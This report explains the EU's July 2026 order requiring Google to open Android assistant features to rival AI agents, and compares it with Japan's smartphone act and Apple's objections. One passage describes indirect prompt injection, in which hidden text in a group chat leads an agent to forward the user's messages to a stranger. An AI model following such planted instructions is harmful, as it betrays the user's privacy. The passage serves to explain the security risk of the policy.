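# Mandated Platform Access for Third-Party AI Agents: Consequences for Safety and Security

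## What does it mean to open a phone's operating system to AI agents by law?

An operating system is the software that runs a phone's hardware and limits what every other program on the phone can do. Almost all phones in Europe run either Google's Android or Apple's iOS. Both companies also offer AI assistants, such as Google's Gemini, which users can ask for help in ordinary language. Competition laws in the European Union and Japan require Apple and Google to let outside software use operating system functions that their own services use. Lawyers and engineers call this interoperability.

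On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, applied the EU requirement to AI by ordering Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. That access includes reading data from other apps and operating those apps for the user. Google must have most of this in place by 1 August 2027. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, according to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission's questions and answers on the decision.

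### What an operating system does between apps

A phone may hold a bank's app and a free game from an unknown developer. The operating system keeps them apart by isolating each app in a sandbox. Android's developer documentation page, *Application Sandbox*, explains that Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the innermost part of the system, enforces the separation. The method comes from shared UNIX computers, which kept each person's files separate, and Android treats each app as a different user. If app A tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, the attempt fails because app A lacks the privileges.

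To use a protected resource or function outside its sandbox, an app needs a permission, granted by the user or the system. Android's developer guide divides what permissions protect into restricted data, such as the user's contacts, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. The system grants low-risk permissions when the user installs the app. For riskier ones, such as location, it prompts the user to allow or deny them. It reserves some permissions for software that carries the operating system's own digital signature, which outside developers do not have.

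A developer can also let other apps fetch selected data, and a user can pick a document to share with another app. In both cases, the developer or the user chooses what is shared. By default, the design prevents a program from looking through the user's chat app for whatever seems relevant and then pressing the buttons in a taxi app, but a capable assistant has to do both.

### One request, four kinds of access

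The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the press release on the July decision, lists booking a taxi among the tasks that users will be able to delegate to a rival assistant. The Commission sorts the Android features at issue into four groups: invocation, context, actions and resources. A request such as "Book me a taxi to the address my friend just sent" draws on all four.

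*Summoning the assistant.* The user is looking at the friend's message and wants to speak to an assistant. On Android, a long press on the home button or navigation handle opens Google's own tools and gives them what is on the screen. Saying "Hey Google" works without touch because a dedicated low-power processor listens continuously for the phrase. The economist Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, reports that Google has kept both routes for itself. To use a rival that runs as an ordinary app, the user has to leave the chat, find the app's icon and tap it, and the rival then starts without receiving what was on the screen.

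An assistant can't act on "the address my friend just sent" unless it can read the message. The message is in the chat app's private storage, which the phone's sandbox prevents other apps from reading. Gemini can get such data through AppSearch, a central store on the phone that makes data from many apps searchable. Android ties access to AppSearch to the role of default assistant, and as Scott Morton explains, only one assistant can hold that role at a time, so no rival can use the store alongside Gemini. With an ordinary app, the user has to copy the address and paste it in.

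An AI assistant can book a taxi through the taxi company's app in two ways. With structured integration, the company builds its app to offer certain actions to assistants, and the assistant calls the booking action and supplies the address. If the company hasn't done this, the assistant can use screen automation, which means operating the app by imitating a user's taps and typing. Android does this in a separate virtual window, so the user can do something else in the meantime. According to the European Commission, both methods have until now been reserved for Google's services. An ordinary app can open the taxi app, but the user then has to type in the address and press the button.

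*Using computing resources.* An ordinary app is less restricted in where it can run its AI model. It can send requests to a model in a data centre or call Google's small on-device models. The European Commission says outside developers can already use the on-device models, but without a guarantee that they will perform as well as they do for Google. Background execution is a more serious limitation. A booking takes several steps, and the user may well lock the phone before they are finished. Google's apps have more freedom than others to keep working once the phone is locked.

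So an ordinary app lacks most of what the first three steps need and part of what the fourth needs. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the decision, argues that a gap at any single stage makes competition on the merits unrealistic. This seems right for the taxi, because an assistant that can find the address but cannot use the taxi app saves the user almost no work.

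AI assistants don't need access to other apps for many requests, such as finding a recipe or explaining a tax form, and Gemini's rivals have done very well with these. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU. *AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, cites this figure in a different context. ChatGPT reached those users without the privileges Gemini has on Android. Lacking those privileges puts rivals at a disadvantage when they try to do things on the phone.

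### Assistants that answer, agents that act

The industry has no settled definition of an AI agent, as Hogan Lovells points out, but a rough distinction separates agents from chatbots and older virtual assistants. A chatbot holds a conversation, while an older virtual assistant, such as the original Siri or Alexa, connects the user to another service or switches on a lamp. An agent takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out, and keeps working after the first instruction. The Commission's proposed definition, in a draft law on cloud computing and AI, describes systems that "perceive and act upon their environment, with a degree of autonomy".

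An AI agent on a phone is an assistant that chooses and carries out steps itself, for example by operating other apps. The same product can act as an agent for some tasks and not for others. Gemini is only answering a question when it tells the user which part of town a friend's address is in, but it is acting as an agent when it opens the taxi app, picks a car and confirms the fare. The difference matters when the software makes a mistake. If the friend sent an old address and then a correction, and the software picks the old one, an assistant that only answers gives a wrong answer, which the user may notice, while an agent sends a car to the wrong street and charges the user's card.

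Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hardly affects ordinary apps. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a message or web page, so that the agent follows them. This works because a language model takes in both the user's request and the material it reads as text, and does not reliably keep the two apart. Apple (2026) lists the attack among its main reasons for alarm in a submission objecting to the Commission's draft measures. In the taxi case, the agent might search a group chat for the address and read a hidden instruction to forward the user's recent messages to a stranger. The attacker only needs to get text to a place where the agent will read it, and does not have to break the sandbox or install anything on the phone.

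### Why competition law reaches this far

Competition authorities became involved in decisions about which program may read which data because the company that makes those decisions also has its own assistant to promote. If Google withholds a function from a rival assistant, Gemini looks better by comparison, whatever its merits. The rival can't easily bypass Google because, as Scott Morton stresses, most people carry one phone and will use only assistants that work on it.

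Scott Morton thinks this has happened before. In August 2024 a United States court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search through exclusive distribution agreements, including one under which it paid Apple about 36% of search revenue for default placement. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's conduct in search, and she thinks they achieved little. She would rather have regulators step in before a market closes to rivals. Her argument is precautionary. She grants that AI services arguably face more robust competition today than search did when Google first signed its exclusive contracts, and that it is unclear how, or whether, Google will try to shut rivals out.

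The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law designed to intervene early. It imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without waiting for proof that they have harmed competition. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give providers of services and hardware free, effective interoperability with the same operating system features that its own services use. A rival's access must be as effective as the access the platform gives its own service. Under a narrow exception, as the European Commission summarises it, gatekeepers may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the operating system and its features, but must justify them. Integrity here does not mean security in general. In an earlier decision on Apple, as Wolters Kluwer recounts, the Commission held that legislators had considered cybersecurity and the protection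 of users' data as grounds for restrictions and had rejected them.

EU legislators adopted the DMA in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, with older disputes in mind, such as those over app stores and accessories. They included "virtual assistants" among the services the law can regulate, but according to Hogan Lovells they were thinking mainly of voice assistants that control connected devices. The Commission first specified in detail what Article 6(7) requires in proceedings it opened against Apple in September 2024, which concerned how other companies' devices connect to an iPhone, according to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*. But the article is worded much more broadly. It covers "hardware and software features" without naming any, and it benefits providers of services in general. The Commission therefore needed no new law for agents, since Android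 was already under the DMA and a company that offers an agent is a provider of services like any other. The Commission opened its Android proceedings on 27 January 2026 and finished them in under six months. It is still unsettled whether an agent can itself count as a "virtual assistant" under the DMA, but that affects the duties of the company behind it, not the company's right of access to Android.

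### The same access, useful and dangerous

The access a rival assistant needs to handle the same taxi request could do harm if its developer is careless or malicious. Microphone access that picks up a spoken command can also pick up a private conversation, and a search that finds the friend's address can also find a letter from a hospital. Software that can press "book" in one app may be able to press "pay" in another, and with background execution it can do so while the phone is in the user's pocket. Engineers cannot allow the useful functions and block the dangerous ones, because they are the same functions.

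Computer security usually follows the principle of least privilege, which says an app should receive only the data strictly necessary for its task. Apple accuses the Commission's draft of abandoning this principle. The principle is sound, but it was much easier to apply to older kinds of software. A torch app needs access only to the lamp, whereas an agent accepts any request in ordinary language, so nobody can say in advance which messages or apps it will need. Either the agent gets broad access from the start, or some system has to narrow its access for each request, which gives whoever runs that system a good deal of power over the agent's business.

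Apple proposes that a "trusted OS agent", a component of the operating system, carry out sensitive requests on behalf of outside assistants. That may well be safer, but it would also route requests such as taxi bookings through a competitor's software. The Commission instead relies on the user's consent, and its final decision also lets Google reserve five of the most sensitive features for assistants that meet set standards of privacy, security and integrity. Apple wrote its submission in May 2026 in response to the draft, so some of its harsher passages, about access for any app, describe a plan that the Commission has since changed.

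Apple and Google remain far from agreement with the European Commission. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the company would keep its new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU because, it said, regulators wanted any AI system to have "nearly unlimited access" to the device. Apple had offered to phase in its intermediary over 18 months. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that this was "not an option", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google is challenging the July decision at the EU General Court, citing privacy and security.

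Apple and Google stand to lose an advantage if rivals get equal access, and the rivals stand to gain one. Both sides' safety claims are therefore worth checking against evidence from people with no stake, though a self-interested warning can still be right. Gemini already has all four kinds of access, so an attacker can target it today with a poisoned message in the group chat. The mandate would give more companies the same access to the phone and limit Google's freedom to choose them.

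## What must Google open on Android under the EU decision of July 2026?

The duty that the European Commission applied to Android is set out in three sentences of Article 6(7) of the DMA. The first requires a gatekeeper to give providers of services and hardware free and effective interoperability with the features "accessed or controlled via" its operating system, as long as those features are also available to its own services or hardware. The second gives a similar right to business users and to companies that compete with services the gatekeeper supplies alongside its platform, "regardless of whether those features are part of the operating system". The third contains the integrity exception.

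The decision therefore covers a feature only if it runs through the operating system and Google's own services can use it. The low-power chip that listens for "Hey Google" clearly meets both conditions. A link between Gemini and Google Maps that runs entirely inside Google's data centres is a harder case, and most of the legal dispute over the decision concerns such cases.

### From opening to decision in under six months

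Google has had to comply with Article 6(7) of the DMA on Android since 7 March 2024. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened case DMA.100220 under Article 8(2), which lets it turn a general duty into detailed instructions and gives it six months to do so. The Commission sent Google its preliminary findings on 27 April and published the draft measures the same day. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026), it took comments until 13 May and adopted the final decision on 16 July.

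Third parties had 16 days to comment on the draft. In its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), the European Commission asked in particular whether the measures would work in practice, whether anything was missing, whether rival developers could build on them and whether the dates were realistic. None of these four questions was about security or privacy, but Apple and others raised both.

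The result is a specification decision. It binds Google but imposes no fine and does not find that Google broke the law. A fine would require a separate non-compliance investigation, which the European Commission (2026) expressly kept open as an option when it announced the proceedings. On 16 July the Commission also issued a parallel order on sharing Google Search data.

The measures fill 32 pages, and the reasoning behind them is in a separate document, the decision. On the day of the announcement, MLex's *EU gives Google DMA specifications on search, interoperability* (2026) came with a "provisional public version of the decision", but Wolters Kluwer noted six days later that the European Commission had yet to publish its full reasoning. The Commission still promises on its case page to publish both documents, and advises reading them together because the decision explains how the features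 work and why Google must open them. Until it publishes them, outsiders can see what Google has to do but have to infer some of the legal grounds.

### The 11 features

The Commission lists 11 features. Google must open six to third-party AI services generally. It may reserve the other five, the restricted features, for assistants certified as meeting privacy, security and integrity standards.

| Feature | What it does on Android | What a rival could do with it | Access |
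|---|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Starts a service over the current screen and gives it contextual data. Google's Circle to Search uses it | Translate or look up what the user is reading | Open |
| Always-on hotword detection | A low-power chip listens for a set phrase, even with the display off | Answer to its own wake word while the user is driving or cooking | Open |
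| Centralised access to apps' data | AppSearch makes data from many apps searchable in one place | Find a booking or an address without going app by app | Restricted |
| Context-aware intelligence | Combines inputs such as screen contents and location, the processing to interpret them, and places to show the result. Google's Magic Cue uses it | Suggest a restaurant during a chat, or show a flight number during a call | Restricted |
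| Ambient data | Supplies a live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Recognise a sound or an object, or guide the user through what is on the screen | Open |
| Structured on-device integration | App Functions lets an app offer actions such as "send a message" | Draft an email or schedule a meeting in the user's usual apps | Restricted |
| Screen automation | Computer Control operates another app in a separate virtual window | Read a shopping list in one app and order the items in a supermarket's app | Restricted |
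| System integration | Connects an assistant to the phone's settings and media controls | Turn on do not disturb, dim the display or turn off Bluetooth | Restricted |
| System-level on-device models | Google's preinstalled models, including Gemini Nano, run on the phone's own hardware | Summarise, proofread or transcribe speech without a connection | Open |
| On-device model implementation | Lets a company install and run its own model on the phone | Use its own speech model and share it with other apps | Open |
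| Background execution | Keeps a task going when the app is not on the screen | Finish an order after the user has locked the phone | Open |

Nibeaudeau (2026), in *A big win for Android interoperability*, describes running into the hotword restriction as an outside developer. He is the Android developer for Home Assistant, a smart-home system with its own voice assistant. The Commission consulted him, and his project stands to gain from the decision. He explains that Android detects the wake word in two stages. First, a small model runs on a digital signal processor, a chip that needs a fraction of the main processor's power. This stage runs in an isolated process that has no network access and cannot extract audio until the model detects a possible wake word. A stronger model on the main processor then checks whether the wake word was spoken.

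Android gave only Google and the phone's manufacturer access to that chip. Home Assistant worked around this by running a small model on the main processor, inside its own app. According to Nibeaudeau, battery use rose from roughly 1% to 15%, and the phone's microphone indicator stayed on permanently because the app needed full microphone access. Users also had to make Home Assistant their default assistant, since Android would not otherwise keep the service alive after a restart. In this case, the function Google kept for itself was also the more private one. With the decision in force, a rival can use the isolated first stage instead of needing full microphone access.

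App developers can limit what assistants reach through two of the restricted features. AppSearch gives assistants only the data that a developer has chosen to store on the phone and share with them, and App Functions covers only the actions that a developer has enabled. A bank that doesn't want rival assistants to use its app can stay out of both. Google has less choice about its own apps, because it must make Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone available through system-level channels.

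The Commission mentions no such choice for screen automation, only the user's consent. Computer Control also works on apps whose developers have built nothing for assistants, so it is probably the most widely useful of the features for taking actions and the hardest for other companies to keep out.

The open features surprisingly include ambient data, even though the Commission justifies the restricted group by saying its features are sensitive. A rival needs no certificate to receive a live stream from the microphone, camera and screen, as long as it meets the conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google. But it may well need a certificate to dim the display, because system integration is restricted. The Commission's questions and answers don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Android apps could already ask the user for access to the microphone and camera,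 so the decision changes less here than it does for features such as Computer Control.

Screen contents are an input to context-aware intelligence, which is restricted to certified assistants, but an assistant without a certificate can apparently still get them through ambient data. It would lack the system's help in turning screen contents into suggestions and access to the places where the system displays those suggestions.

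Two of the features concern on-device models. The first is a modest change that guarantees equal performance to outside developers calling Gemini Nano, who have lacked that guarantee. The second lets a rival run its own model with the same access to the phone's hardware that Google's models have, and offer that model to other apps on the phone. For example, a company with a good speech model for a smaller European language could supply it to every app whose developer wanted it.

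### Rules that apply to every feature

Google may not charge for any of this. Its solutions for rivals must be "equally effective". According to Nibeaudeau, the measures apply that standard to ease of use, speed and energy consumption. Google may not make rivals' users go through unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra steps. It must also supply complete documentation, let developers test the features before release and give them technical help.

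Under the measures, as quoted by Nibeaudeau, Google also "shall not subject access to features to the app holding a default role". Users will no longer have to replace Gemini as their default assistant to give a rival access to these features. They can keep Gemini for calls and messages and use another assistant to control their smart home.

Google must maintain parity as Gemini improves. When it adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get that function at the same time as Google's own services. If Google builds a new feature outside the 11, only the general duty in Article 6(7) applies, with no instructions on how to meet it. Because these products change quickly, the difference between a new function and a new feature could become contentious, and Google will be the first to decide which one it has built.

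The rules cover all Android devices, including those made by Samsung and other companies. Google must do the engineering and cannot pass it on to device makers. Device makers may still customise Android, preinstall apps and sell the default positions on their phones, provided their changes don't impede interoperability. They do not have to add hardware, so low-power hotword detection will work for rivals only on phones that have the necessary chip, and rivals can't count on having the same functions on every phone.

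For every feature, the user chooses which assistants to install and can explicitly consent to what each one may access.

Google must include the measures in Android 18, the next major release, and finish by 1 August 2027. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to support concurrent hotword detection, which lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Between the two deadlines, users may have to choose which assistant can listen. For the restricted features, Google must publish the final certification terms by 1 May 2027 and start accepting applications that day.

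A phone that never receives Android 18 will presumably not get the new functions. Nibeaudeau is assuming so, and plans for Home Assistant to use the low-power chip on newer phones and keep its workaround, which uses more battery, on the rest.

### How the final measures differ from the draft

The April draft was more demanding and would have opened every feature to all apps. Wolters Kluwer points out that the five features now restricted are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competitor. The draft also included a separate feature, proactive suggestions, which would have let any third-party app contribute to suggestions on the phone and display them. The final measures omit this feature, though a rival can still build its own suggestions through context-aware intelligence. That may be enough for a large AI company, but a small developer that only wanted its app's content to appear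 among the suggestions Android already makes has lost more.

The Commission counts 11 surviving features, and its count is the better one to use. The Wolters Kluwer commentary counts 12 of the original 13 because it includes "integration with first-party services" (access to Google's own apps), which it says was renamed "features for access to resources". In the Commission's scheme, that phrase is the heading for a group of three features, and access to Google's apps now comes under structured on-device integration.

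The final text also changed the draft's requirements on programming interfaces (APIs), the documented commands through which one program calls on another. For hotword detection, the draft required Google to create an API, or open existing ones, so that developers could register their sound models. The final text requires only that developers have "the ability to enrol a sound model". For models that rivals install themselves, the draft required Google to give rivals the same privileged APIs that its AICore component uses, or equivalents. The final text requires the same functionalities, except those that only internal parts of the operating system can use. Google still has a general obligation to provide well-documented APIs where they are relevant to the measures.

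Wolters Kluwer regards this as a real loss. Anyone can call an API and check its behavior against the documentation, but checking an outcome means testing a rival's assistant against Gemini, which takes staff and time the Commission may not have. This is a fair worry, but Google could also undermine a rule that prescribes APIs by publishing an API that works badly. Nibeaudeau fears this kind of "malicious compliance" and takes some comfort from the outcome standard. Part of that standard is easy to measure. For example, if a rival's wake word uses several times as much battery as "Hey Google" on the same phone, Google will struggle to argue that the two are equally effective.

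The decision also pushed back the draft's early 2027 deadlines, so rivals will wait about half a year longer for most features. Wolters Kluwer gives August 2028 as the new deadline for all always-on hotword detection, but the Commission applies that date only to concurrent detection.

The public will also see less of the process. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of report: an initial report, monthly reports, a pre-release and a final report for each feature, and a report every six months. The decision requires a publishable version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. The Commission still gets the monthly reports, but rivals that might have spotted a problem in them and complained early will often learn of it only when the feature ships. The Commission's staff will therefore have to find more of the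 problems themselves.

### Does the decision go further than the law?

Apple thinks the draft exceeded Article 6(7) in four ways. It acknowledges in its submission that the measures don't bind it, but it objects because it expects the same reading of the law would spread to iOS. The Commission has not published a point-by-point reply, but the final measures and its decision on Apple of 19 March 2025 contain some answers.

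Two of the arguments concern what it means for a feature to be available to Google. Apple objects that the draft required features that do not exist. It names wake words customised by the user and several always-on wake-word models running at once, neither of which Google appears to have for its own services. Apple argues that Article 6(7) is about equal treatment, so there is no inequality to correct when Google's own services also lack a feature.

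The Commission kept concurrent detection and gave Google an extra year to build it. Whether Apple is right depends on how broadly the feature is described. If the feature is one model listening for one company's phrase, Google already has it and would have to build something new to support two. If it is low-power listening, Google has it all day, and a rival that can use it only by displacing Gemini does not have equally effective access. The broader description fits the purpose of the law better. But Apple is right that someone will have to write new system software, and the extra year suggests the Commission knows this. Apple's case on customised wake words depends on who chooses the phrase. Google chose "Hey Google", so letting a rival choose its own phrase gives it parity, while letting users make up a phrase may go beyond that.

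Apple also objects to the draft's requirement that access extend to "use cases that Alphabet does not offer". It argues that if Google has no competing product, there is again nothing to equalise, and parity becomes an open-ended right to use the platform. On safety, Apple argues that a gatekeeper can judge whether a restriction is proportionate only when it knows what the access is for, so a rule that covers every conceivable use leaves the integrity exception with little effect.

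In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission held that Article 6(7) places no limits on "beneficiaries, apps, products and use cases" once a feature is available to the gatekeeper, and that the gatekeeper may not choose who benefits. The text partly supports this reading, since it refers to the same features but not to the same uses. Rivals would also have little room to innovate if they could only copy what Gemini does. But this is the Commission's own reading, which Apple disputes, and the Commission has since softened its practice by letting Google restrict five features to certified services.

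Apple's other two arguments concern the requirement that a feature run through the operating system. The draft required Google to let rivals read and write data in its own apps, such as YouTube, Maps and Keep. Apple replies that these are separate services, and that Article 6(7) doesn't apply if Gemini reaches them through the cloud, because they are then not accessed "via" the operating system. The Commission had relied on the article's second sentence, which mentions services provided together with the operating system. Apple reads that sentence as specifying which companies may claim access, but not whose services they may claim access to. It takes the words "regardless of whether those features are part of the operating system" to mean things like hardware components, which Android controls but which aren't part of it.

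This objection seems to have the strongest basis of the four in the legal text, and the final measures appear to partly address it. Google must now offer access to eight named apps through "operating system-level integration channels", so that access runs through Android. Keep, one of the apps Apple had cited, is no longer on the list. But where Gemini connects to an app without going through the phone at all, Google could still argue that the Commission has made it build a new channel, which would revive the complaint about having to provide features that don't exist.

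The remaining argument is about Gemini Nano. The draft treated Google's on-device models as features of Android that rivals must be able to use. It also treated them as competing products by requiring that outside models get the same hardware resources. Apple says a component cannot be both. In its view, if Gemini Nano is part of the operating system, rivals may use it but have no claim to whatever it uses internally. If it is a separate service, rivals may claim the resources it runs on, but not the model. Apple says the draft also treated Android System Intelligence, a component that handles data about the user's context, in both ways.

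The Commission now describes Gemini Nano as part of the designated operating system, which settles how it is classified and justifies the first duty. It has still kept the second duty, with the exception for functions that only internal components can use. That choice could be defended on the ground that the relevant service for comparison may be an assistant such as Gemini, which benefits when Google's models get priority on the phone's processor. A rival assistant with its own model would then deserve the same priority. The published measures may not be enough to tell whether the Commission reasons this way.

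Commentators who don't own a phone platform also disagree. The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) objected that the draft's general rules amounted to de facto public utility regulation. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*, also about the draft, accepts that the Commission is free to apply Article 6(7) to new technology where a gatekeeper's features don't work with rivals' products, but doubts that the DMA is a good instrument for addressing AI directly. That doubt is more about policy than legality, and the court will be concerned with legality.

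### Google's challenge in court

On 28 September 2026, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26). Digital Policy Alert lists the decision as under appeal and records no later step.

Google has said little publicly about its legal arguments beyond the privacy and security grounds that Telecompaper reports. On the day of the decision, Foo quoted Google's lawyer Kent Walker in Reuters as saying that the rulings "discount extensive evidence of user harm". The most quoted line from the appeal is a warning by Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, of "irreversible harm" to privacy. Sood (2026) makes clear in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that Bethell was talking about handing over people's search queries, so his warning is not evidence about assistants on Android.

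Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports Google's position that Android is already open to other services. This is partly true for some features, since users can install any assistant and developers could call Gemini Nano before the decision. But it is hard to reconcile with Computer Control, which the Commission says Google has reserved for its own services, or with the hotword chip that Home Assistant could not use.

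An action for annulment does not by itself suspend an EU decision, so unless the court orders otherwise, Google has to keep building towards August 2027 while a challenge is pending. The judgment may well come too late to spare Google the work. For example, the General Court (2026) ruled on 8 July 2026 in cases about Apple's designation as a gatekeeper, two of which had been before it since 2023.

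## What do Japan's smartphone act and the EU rules for Apple require?

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act (MSCA) had been in full effect since 18 December 2025 when the European Commission issued its Android order. Like the EU rules, the act requires Apple and Google to let other companies use the operating system functions that their own apps use, but it allows them to refuse on more grounds. Apple has responded to the Japanese law by letting rival voice apps use the iPhone's side button, which it allows nowhere else, and to the EU rules by keeping its own new assistant off the iPhone there.

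### Who the Japanese act binds and what it forbids

The MSCA regulates four kinds of smartphone software: operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), the national competition authority, designates the companies whose business in any of these exceeds a size set by cabinet order. The JFTC's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software* (2024) says Japan wanted fixed rules because proving a case under ordinary antitrust law takes very long, and new competitors rarely enter these markets to correct the problem in the meantime.

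In March 2025 the JFTC designated Google, Apple and Apple's subsidiary iTunes K.K., which helps run the App Store in Japan. In July it issued detailed guidelines, which Wolters Kluwer's *Japan’s Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines* (2025) analyses provision by provision.

AI assistants are not among the four regulated kinds of software. The 2023 government study that led to the act recommended choice screens for voice assistants as well as for browsers and search. The JFTC's outline of the act mentions choice screens for browsers, search services "and the like". Developers of rival assistants therefore have to rely mainly on Article 7(ii), which forbids a designated company to prevent other businesses from using operating system functions with performance equivalent to what its own apps get.

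The guidelines make a breach fairly easy to establish. The JFTC only has to show that a company's conduct is highly likely to make things difficult for a rival, not that the rival's product became impossible to offer or that competition suffered. Indirect obstacles count as well as outright bans. The JFTC considers the nature, duration and effect of the conduct.

The guidelines are more lenient about how a company provides access. Wolters Kluwer reads them as requiring a company to offer rivals comparable functionality, but not the same technical means it uses itself. Open Web Advocacy, a group that wants Apple to admit rival browser engines, also notes in *Japan* that the act allows alternative programming interfaces. Apple could therefore answer a request for screen contents with a filtered feed, provided the feed worked as well for the rival as the original does for Siri.

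Apple has told the JFTC that the duty should apply only when the other company uses a technology for the same purpose as Apple does. It made almost the same argument against the Android draft in Europe. This limit would matter a lot for assistants. If Siri reads the screen to answer questions about it, a rival that wanted to read the screen to warn elderly users about scams might have no right to the same access. Article 7(ii), as the guidelines explain it, compares functions and performance and doesn't obviously limit the duty to uses with the same purpose.

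Article 13, which has no equivalent in the DMA, requires the companies to disclose changes to the specifications of their operating systems and browsers. This could help assistant developers, whose products may stop working when the platform changes a function they depend on.

### Annual reports, then talks, then penalties

The JFTC intends to enforce the act mostly through dialogue with the companies. Apple and Google must file compliance reports, which are annual according to PocketGamer.biz's *Japan orders Apple and Google to open payment systems*. The JFTC reviews and publishes the reports and questions the companies about them. App developers and other businesses can also send it information, so a developer whose assistant can't access a function can complain to the JFTC.

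The JFTC takes formal measures if it finds a violation, or if talks fail to fix a practice that looks like a problem. For prohibited conduct, including a breach of Article 7, it can issue a cease-and-desist order and impose a surcharge of 20% of relevant turnover. That rate is high, but it is hard to say what the relevant turnover would be for an operating system function that the company gives away. If a company breaches a duty to take a positive step, such as making default settings easy to change, the JFTC first issues a recommendation and then an order.

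The act also lets the JFTC consult other ministries on security, privacy and the protection of minors, and lets those ministries offer their views unasked. In a September 2025 response to the EU's review of the DMA, Apple (2025) called for the law's repeal. Failing that, it wanted an independent agency to enforce the DMA, with a duty to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies. Japan's provision is a weaker form of that duty, since the JFTC may consult the ministries but still makes the decision.

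### When may a company refuse?

A company that restricts access can defend itself by showing a justifiable reason. It has to get through three steps.

1. The restriction must serve a purpose on a closed list. The list consists of cybersecurity, the protection of users' information, the protection of minors, the physical safety of the phone and the prevention of crimes committed with smartphones.
2. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose.
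3. The company must have no practical way to achieve the purpose that restricts competition less.

The JFTC's 2024 outline named only security, privacy and the protection of minors as grounds a company could invoke, but allowed for others. Slaughter and May's *Japan starts public consultation on draft rules for smartphone software competition* reported that the draft rules added two more. Wolters Kluwer stresses that the list is now complete, so a company can't invoke the quality of its users' experience, for example.

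In the guidelines' example of the third step, a company shows every user who tries to install an alternative app store a warning suggesting that such stores are unsafe. Security is a legitimate purpose, but the blanket warning isn't justified because the company could protect users by reviewing the stores.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which had also urged an American appeals court to protect cybersecurity in the dispute between Epic Games and Apple, strongly supported the exception and wants other countries to copy it. It also asked the JFTC to let companies impose reasonable limits and warn users about alternative stores. The warning example suggests that the group got only part of what it asked for, because a company may still be able to warn users about a store it has reason to distrust but can't discourage them from using alternative stores in general.

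### Could Apple refuse a rival assistant access to the screen?

Suppose Siri can read an iPhone's screen, and the developer of a rival assistant asks for the same function in Japan. Apple might argue that Article 7(ii) only protects apps from unequal treatment compared with Apple's own apps, and that Siri is part of iOS rather than an app. This argument would be hard to maintain for Siri AI, the new version Apple announced in June 2026, because it comes with a dedicated app. Apple might also point out that users can give the rival a screenshot, but that is slower and more awkward than what Siri does, so it is unlikely to count as equivalent performance.

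Apple would then have to justify the refusal, and it could easily cite a purpose on the list. A phone's screen may show a bank balance, a login code or a message from a doctor, so both cybersecurity and the protection of users' information are relevant.

A complete refusal would probably fail at the third step because Apple could instead ask for the user's consent each time, display an indicator while the assistant is reading, hide password fields, or review the assistant before granting access. The JFTC prefers reviews to blanket warnings, which suggests that it would expect Apple to consider reviewing the assistant.

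Apple has itself proposed a less restrictive means. It told the EU that an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, would let other assistants "safely access the same features and capabilities as Siri AI", in the words of its June announcement. That claim would make it awkward for Apple to argue in Japan that only a permanent refusal can protect users.

Apple would have a better chance if it did not refuse access completely. It could deny direct access but offer the intermediary, since the guidelines call for comparable functionality, not identical means. It could ask for time to build the intermediary, though it would have to show that it needed all the time it took. Or it could turn down one developer with a record of leaking users' data. The Japanese test would let Apple attach conditions to access, but probably not reserve screen access for Siri indefinitely.

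Google's position in Japan may become harder to defend too. The EU order doesn't apply there, but once Google has built safe access for rivals on European phones, it will struggle to persuade the JFTC that there is no less restrictive option.

### What a rival assistant can do on an iPhone in Japan

The clearest change for assistants so far came with iOS 26.2, which lets users in Japan set the iPhone's side button to open another company's voice app instead of Siri. According to Apple's *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*, the developer adds an entitlement (a special authorisation) to the app and defines an action that opens its conversation screen and starts an audio session. The user then presses and holds the button to open the app and talk to it.

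Users must have an Apple Account set to Japan and physically be in Japan to use the function. Visitors with foreign accounts therefore can't use it, and residents lose access when they travel abroad.

The function only lets the user summon the assistant, which is the first of the four kinds of access that a taxi booking needs. Apple's documentation describes no way for the app to receive what was on the screen when the user pressed the button, or to operate other apps. The assistant therefore won't know the friend's address unless the user reads it out or pastes it in, and the side button doesn't let it press "book" in the taxi company's app. The function also requires a button press, so it doesn't help rival companies that want their assistants to respond to their own wake words.

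Even launching the assistant may not match launching Siri. A developer's blog post, *iOS 26.2*, says that recording seems to start only after the app has opened, so users may have to wait between pressing the button and speaking. They also end up inside the assistant's app. The writer had not yet used the function, and the delay may be trivial on a fast phone. But if it is noticeable, a developer could complain to the JFTC that the performance isn't equivalent to Siri's.

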